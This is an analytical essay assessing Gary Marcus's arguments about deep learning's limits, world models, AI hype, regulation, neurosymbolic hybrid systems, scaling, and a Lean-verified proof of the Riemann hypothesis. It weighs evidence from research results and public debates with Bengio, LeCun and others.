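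For robotics, the standard is Rosie, the robot housekeeper from *The Jetsons*. She would have to work out what was happening in a home full of people and pets and adjust her plans as things changed, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner can get by with very little understanding. Marcus and Davis recommend starting with time, space, causality and basic knowledge of objects and people, in a system that can keep track of individuals, which was also the issue with Zavy.

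Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects this kind of remedy. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods that learn from more data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in. According to Scientific American, he still thinks adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Another complaint is that Marcus's examples become outdated. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of the book repeats the book's claim that Google, when asked how long Elon Musk had been alive, would give his date of birth but not his age, then adds that search engines have since improved.

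Some of the examples are indeed out of date. Any current chatbot can answer the questions about Chloe, Musk and the polyester shirt, as well as new ones of the same type, so memorizing famous examples can't be the whole explanation. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning had "little to offer" such problems, but he was wrong about written questions.

The physical examples have held up better. In the *Six questions* essay, Marcus asked whether a car that had trained by day could drive at night, in snow, or past a detour sign missing from its map. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers by day and night in several American cities. But when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of them stopped in the road and Waymo suspended its service. A household robot like Rosie is still some way off. When 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot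 in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned.

### Can a network learn a model of the world?

Many researchers who agree that AI needs world models expect networks to learn them. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. At best, this program misread 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly a quarter when they used an untrained model. When they altered the activity to represent a different position, the model predicted the moves that were legal in the new position, with an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the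 activity alone.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar, on a small scale, in Claude, a commercial LLM. When completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, it produced "Sacramento".

The evidence on the other side comes from tests of how coherent such models are. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, a 2024 notice in Communications of the ACM, reports work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York, and it gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time. When they closed 1% of the streets, the figure fell to 67%. The map they reconstructed from its answers had streets that don't exist, some running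 over the top of others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and three colleagues trained a model to predict planets' orbits, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets. The formula that best fitted its answers was not Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

The two sides partly mean different things by "world model". If it is any internal state that tracks a situation and guides the output, the Othello network has one. Marcus wants one that still works when the situation changes, such as when a street is closed. By that standard, networks sometimes learn world models and sometimes only appear to, and high accuracy on familiar cases doesn't show which. This supports his concern about reliability, but his remark to Hoffmann that LLMs don't really represent what a man or a boat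 is is too sweeping.

Marcus argued that newer GPT models answered more questions correctly but still had the same underlying problem. Scott Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that human world models are also a patchwork, and may come from the same sort of pattern-matching. He cited Alexander Luria's interviews with Central Asian peasants in the 1930s, some of whom refused to draw conclusions about the color of bears in places they had never seen. This weakens the case for a sharp distinction between pattern-matching and understanding, though a taxi driver who knew New York would still find a way around the closed street.

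### Six questions for a press release

In the 2018 paper, Marcus warned that exaggerated promises could bring on another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest like the one that followed the critical Lighthill report of 1973. He thought driverless cars might set it off. But his "largest fear" was that the field would get stuck in a "local minimum". The phrase comes from the mathematics of training, where a program that reduces its error in small steps can settle on a solution that is better than any nearby but worse than others further away. Marcus meant that researchers might keep refining one convenient kind of model and neglect riskier ideas.

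There has been no AI winter so far. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, a July 2024 post, Marcus wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out". Less than two years later, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, he reported that Anthropic expected its first profitable quarter, though he attributed much of the projected $559 million profit to a one-time discount on computing. His fear that AI research is stuck in a local minimum is harder to test, because nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced. Hao shares this fear, arguing that corporate money has narrowed AI research and that this matters whether or not Marcus is right about the alternative.

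The *Six questions* essay told the public how to resist the hype. Its main exhibit was a *Newsweek* headline from 2018 announcing that robots could now read better than humans, which rested on Microsoft's modest progress on an easy test. For any such story, Marcus and Davis suggest asking:

1. What did the system actually do?
2. How general is the result?
3. Is there a demonstration that outsiders can try?
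4. If it is better than humans, which humans, and by how much?
5. How far does it take us towards genuine AI?
6. How robust is it?

Marcus was still asking most of these questions on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or given a failure rate, and that nobody could tell whether the method would work outside mathematics. He wrote that it might be a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data. He had made the same point about failures in May, saying of an earlier OpenAI result that "we have a numerator but not a denominator".

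The questions are less relevant to a proof than to a reading test. A reading score is only a sample of what a system can do, so its meaning depends on the failure rate and the choice of test. A proof that passes a computer check is correct however many attempts failed before it. The unreported number of attempts still affects what the result implies about cost and about other fields, and Marcus's criticism is sound on those points.

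His reading of the Riemann proof is more one-sided. In his post on the proof, Marcus wrote that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have found it alone. Singal (2026) notes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Alpöge himself gave more of the credit to the AI. A reader commenting on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, had joked that Marcus would one day object that AI had solved only five of the six open Millennium Prize Problems, which then included the Riemann hypothesis.

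### Where the call for regulation came from

Very little of this early work is addressed to governments. The risks Marcus discussed in 2018 were that investors would be disappointed and the science would stall, and he wrote that apocalyptic fears still seemed like science fiction. The chapter on trust in *Rebooting AI* treats it mainly as a matter of engineering, with advice such as building in backups and planning for failure. The nearest precedent is a 2017 article in *The New York Times*, in which Marcus proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European center for particle physics. The laboratory would have done research but not placed limits on anyone else.

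The change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the title of a post at Communications of the ACM, he wrote that scientists, governments and corporations "urgently need to work together" on AI risk. In April 2023 he and Anka Reuel called for an international AI agency in *The Economist*, and in May he testified to the Senate beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Both men urged the senators to consider regulation, but according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Altman has since dropped his calls for caution.

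*Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) turned the testimony into a policy program, with chapters on data rights, transparency, liability and a national AI agency, among other things. The newsletter's politics are therefore mostly new, though they rest on the old diagnosis that AI systems are unreliable. If companies can't fix that, somebody else has to limit the damage. The book's last demand, for research into trustworthy AI, is the only one that would have fitted easily into *Rebooting AI*. Courts have begun to act on liability without waiting for an agency. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects cases of hallucination on his weblog, noted in 2026 that a German court had held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries.

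## Hybrid systems and the claim of vindication

Marcus has recommended much the same remedy for decades. In the 2018 paper, he wrote that researchers should keep deep learning, but "simply as one tool among many", and join it to symbolic systems. Networks would still recognize images and sounds, while symbolic systems handled inference and abstraction. He admitted that symbolic systems had often been brittle on their own, but their builders had worked with far less data and computing power.

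The paper doesn't settle how to join the two. In one place, Marcus compares a hybrid to the brain, where some regions handle perception and others more abstract thought. In another, he says he has long wanted neural networks to include "microprocessor-like operations", such as storing, copying and comparing values. One project he cited as a start is DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, a network that learns to read from and write to an external memory.

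### "Mostly wrong"

When the economist Erik Brynjolfsson praised the paper on Twitter, Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, replied that it was "mostly wrong nevertheless". In the July 2025 post *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus writes that LeCun "was never able to articulate his concerns". That isn't quite fair, because LeCun endorsed a ten-tweet rebuttal by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018). Dietterich argued that deep learning does more than match inputs to outputs. A translation network, he wrote, reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates a new one, and does this better than anything symbolic AI had produced.

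LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which people label the training examples. This was the better objection. Marcus did discuss learning without labels, such as training a network to predict the next frame of a film, but he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". LLMs are first trained in much this way, to predict the next word of unlabelled text, and they are far better at open-ended inference than anything available in 2018. But in the exchanges that Synced reported, neither critic addressed Marcus's main point, about generalizing beyond the training examples.

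### What Marcus and Bengio disagreed about

The Montreal debate of December 2019 was friendlier. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* calls it "remarkably civil", and AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports common ground on hybrid systems and differences over terminology and history.

Marcus and Bengio both thought that existing networks generalized poorly outside their training data and needed to reason better. Marcus wanted to add symbols and to build in some structure from the start, as he believes evolution did for the human mind. Bengio wanted networks to learn the slow, deliberate thinking that psychologists call System 2, in addition to the quick, habitual thinking of System 1. *Meeting of the Minds*, a report on a conference talk, describes his idea of a "consciousness prior" made up of high-level variables that would let a system track abstract changes in the world.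 Bengio's reading list for the debate, on Montreal.AI's page *The Best Way Forward For AI*, also includes work on networks that divide themselves into modules and on learning cause and effect from data.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) was sympathetic to the work on modules and causes but doubted that it would be enough. He was encouraged that Bengio had talked in the debate about passing variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages. But Bengio wanted such operations to emerge inside a network. After the debate, Bengio bet that "deep learning variants can achieve the form of symbolic-like computation" that people may perform, with human limits, such as coping with only a few levels of recursion (structures nested inside others of the same kind). He thought this would avoid the main inefficiency of classical AI, searching through enormous numbers of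 possibilities, and would make learning and handling uncertainty easier.

Marcus later wrote in Noema that Bengio had "explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation". Bengio did reject the classical machinery, but Marcus left out that he expected networks to do something similar by other means.

In his written exchange with Bengio over the term "deep learning", Marcus titled his first reply "The Deep Learning Pivot" because he thought Bengio was moving away from deep learning as people had practised it. He titled a later reply "A research program is not a set of techniques". Bengio answered with a broad definition that covers machines that build useful internal representations out of learned functions. On that definition, attention and learned memory are still deep learning. The dispute affects who can claim credit later. If "deep learning" covers any trainable network, no successful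 network can count against it, and "hybrid" can be defined just as broadly in Marcus's favour.

### Four steps, and a way to lose

*The Next Decade in AI* gives the fullest version of the remedy. Marcus aims for what he calls robust AI, which would apply its knowledge reliably across many situations, as an ordinary adult does. He contrasts it with "pointillistic" intelligence, which gets many cases right but fails on others that look much the same. His main example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. When he gave it a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it continued with seventeen frogs on the log.

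The first of the paper's four steps is a hybrid architecture that combines operations over variables with a way of learning, because symbols alone don't provide one.

The second is a large stock of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal. Anyone who knows that liquid escapes from a broken bottle can apply this to bottles of any size, color or contents. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had tried since 1984 to write down such knowledge by hand. The work had taken thousands of person-years, and Marcus admitted that the results had "not been compelling". He therefore expected machines to learn most of this knowledge.

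The third step is reasoning, and the fourth is cognitive models, Marcus's term for world models. He called the need for such models his "strongest, most central claim" and argued that without them AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". He considered a hybrid architecture necessary but not sufficient.

The paper also offers a more useful test than anything in the newsletter's later arguments. Marcus pointed out that a designer could build symbol manipulation into a network without realizing it, so researchers can't classify a system by its label. They have to look inside and check whether its parts correspond to variables, bindings and operations. Marcus wrote that a successful network with such parts would be a victory for both neural networks and symbol manipulation, while one without them would be a defeat for symbol manipulation.

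LeCun's fuller rebuttal came in June 2022, in an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* argues that networks can learn symbolic reasoning from examples, without anyone building it in. Browning and LeCun agreed that scaling up alone would not produce human-like intelligence. In an extract on the page *[LeCun][Symbolic] What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), the real question is whether symbol manipulation has to be "hard-coded" or can be "learned". They added that critics had announced insurmountable walls since the 1960s, and that each had "proved a temporary hurdle".

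Marcus's reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, treated a network that learns to manipulate symbols as a kind of hybrid. That is consistent with his 2020 test, but it concedes a lot, because it makes his position hard to distinguish from Bengio's. The variables that researchers have since found inside Llama 3 would support both positions. They weaken only the practical advice to build in symbol manipulation, since engineers have less reason to build in what training supplies.

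Marcus has a good answer to people who want AI systems to learn everything. In *Meta’s LeCun is finally coming around to the things I said*, he remarked that LeCun's greatest contribution to AI was convolution, which is itself built-in structure.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

The newsletter's case for vindication, set out at length in the July 2025 post, comes down to this:

1. Making networks bigger and training them on more data is not enough, and the returns are diminishing.
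2. The best recent systems improve on plain networks by adding symbolic tools.
3. So the early work, which called for combining the two, was right.

The first premise comes from Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which opens with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists. Marcus disputed the slogan "scale is all you need", arguing that more data and computing power would not by themselves cure errors of reasoning, hallucination and misalignment (behavior that departs from what people want). A month later, OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, and Sam Altman tweeted: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Two years later, Marcus wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". By November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen was saying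 that several models seemed to be hitting the same ceiling.

Marcus now says he meant scaling "as it was then defined", that is, the initial training on text. He was right in that narrow sense. The companies didn't get rid of hallucinations by making models bigger, and they turned to other methods. But he wrote "deep learning" in the title, and the most important of those methods was also deep learning.

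In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek trained an existing LLM by reinforcement alone, and its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Neither a larger network nor a code interpreter can explain the gain, because the model stayed the same size and had no tools.

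Marcus could point out that DeepSeek used simple programs to check the model's answers during training. He already counts training on the output of symbolic rules as borrowing from symbolic AI. But the finished model solves the problems without those programs, so whatever they contributed is now in the network's weights.

### What the tools added

The second premise is sound. In 2023 OpenAI began letting its models write and run Python programs, and Marcus is right that this often helps. He called a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". The graph showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.

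The scores support Marcus less than he suggests. xAI reported 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools and 38.6% with them, a gain of 13 points. But GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored only about 3% without tools, so better networks and better training had added about 22 points. The tools also included web search, which helps by finding facts as well as by running any explicit procedure. This comparison is rough because the models came from different companies, but it doesn't fit his suggestion that a lot of recent improvement comes from tools "rather than scaling".

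A better experiment for his purposes comes from Tufts University, where researchers gave a simulated robot arm a block-moving version of the Tower of Hanoi. In their hybrid system, a symbolic planner worked out the order of the moves, and trained networks controlled the arm. They compared it with vision-language-action models, which are networks that go directly from camera images and instructions to movements. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time, and none of the vision-language-action models ever succeeded.

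The hybrid is close to what Marcus asked for in 2018, with learning for perception and movement and symbols for planning. But the puzzle suits a symbolic planner perfectly, whereas a household robot would have to plan for messier situations in which nobody can list the legal moves. The zero on four blocks is also a little less dramatic than it looks, because four blocks take at least 15 moves and three take 7. A system that made errors at a constant rate per move and finished the three-block puzzle 34% of the time would finish the four-block one only about 10% of the time. The hybrid's large lead on three blocks is therefore stronger evidence than the zero.

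### A tool outside or symbols inside

Whether these results vindicate Marcus depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, says that an LLM with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was too, because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church" in their survey, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

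The term "hybrid" can get too broad. Every neural network runs on ordinary symbolic software, as Marcus noted in 2020, yet he classes GPT-2 as a pure LLM. A system can reasonably be called a hybrid if an explicit program does part of the task while the system is in use. By that standard, o3 is a hybrid when it runs Python. So is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which ordinary software runs the loop that lets an LLM read files, edit them and execute commands. Marcus titled his 2026 post on Claude Code "The biggest advance in AI since the LLM".

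Some critics reply that wrapping a model in conventional software is just engineering. They say Marcus used to claim that LLMs are the wrong approach and has retreated to the weaker claim that they work better with tools. Marcus answers that he never wanted to abandon deep learning, and his earlier writing supports this. The subtitle of his 2018 Nautilus article, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, says that AI will need both deep learning and symbols. Marcus also wrote on X that he does not see the laboratories' use of such tools as a failure.

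But that reply answers only part of the objection, because his early texts called for more than tools. In *The Algebraic Mind*, symbols were part of the mind's machinery. The 2018 paper allowed for separate components, and its mention of screwdrivers and wrenches fits a model that calls a program. But the microprocessor-like operations were meant to be inside the network. *Rebooting AI* argued for a foundation of common sense about time, space and causality, which a Python interpreter does not supply.

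The division of labor also differs from the one Marcus expected, in which networks would handle perception and symbolic systems would do the inference. In Claude Code, the network does most of the inference. It works out what the user wants, chooses an approach, writes the program and interprets the output. The interpreter executes the program exactly as written and can't check whether it was the right one to write. As Marcus says, the developers built in the connection to the interpreter, but the model learned how to write the code and when to run it.

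Marcus concedes part of this. In the July 2025 post, he doubts that anyone has found the right combination, says that adding an interpreter is not enough, and suspects that LLMs should not be at the center. He also writes there that code agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks that require reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with his later enthusiasm for Claude Code. In his interview with Communications of the ACM, he says that combining fast, reflexive processing with slow, deliberate processing would get AI only "part of the way there". So the early work was right that networks gain from symbolic tools, but its deeper claim, that reliable AI needs symbols and models of the world in its foundations, has not yet been vindicated.

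### What Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics ought to be the best case for hybrids, because a proof is a symbolic object. A proof checker can help produce one in three ways. It can take part in the search by testing each step as the AI proposes it, supply a training signal by rewarding a network for proofs that pass, or only check the finished proof.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Marcus welcomed in his July 2024 post on neurosymbolic AI, used Lean in all three ways. It and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker such as Lean.

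The Riemann hypothesis is much harder, and Lean mattered more. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) says the Lean community had to establish that the formal statement matched the informal one and that the code compiled, proved the stated theorem, and didn't exploit a bug in Lean's core. The community certified the proof the next day. Without a program to check it, mathematicians could hardly have accepted such a long argument so quickly, if at all.

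In his post of 22 November, Marcus goes further and describes Lean as a "symbolic AI solving system". He adds that the work relied heavily on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalized mathematics. Mathlib did supply definitions and known theorems, and Lean has routines that fill in small steps. Lean's rejection of a step can also steer the search, because it immediately signals that the AI has to try something else. But Lean doesn't devise strategies for proofs, and Claude and Alpöge came up with this one.

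Anthropic had already described a case in which the order of events is clearer. An earlier Claude model, asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, failed to settle it but found a new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Claude offered to write up its findings, and two mathematicians examined them while Claude and another employee produced a formal proof in Lean. The proof was therefore a check on a discovery Claude had already made.

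Marcus also attributes the Riemann proof to Alpöge's months of guidance. That guidance may have been essential for this problem, but it is not required in general. Torres cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, who compares the proof with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI has not explained how much proof checkers contributed to that model's training, so Lean may have played a larger part than is apparent from the prompts.

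Marcus likens the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison suits Lean better than Claude, which also writes software and answers questions about medicine, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and few fields have anything like Lean. Programmers can run tests, but these miss some errors, and doctors may have to wait years to find out whether a treatment worked.
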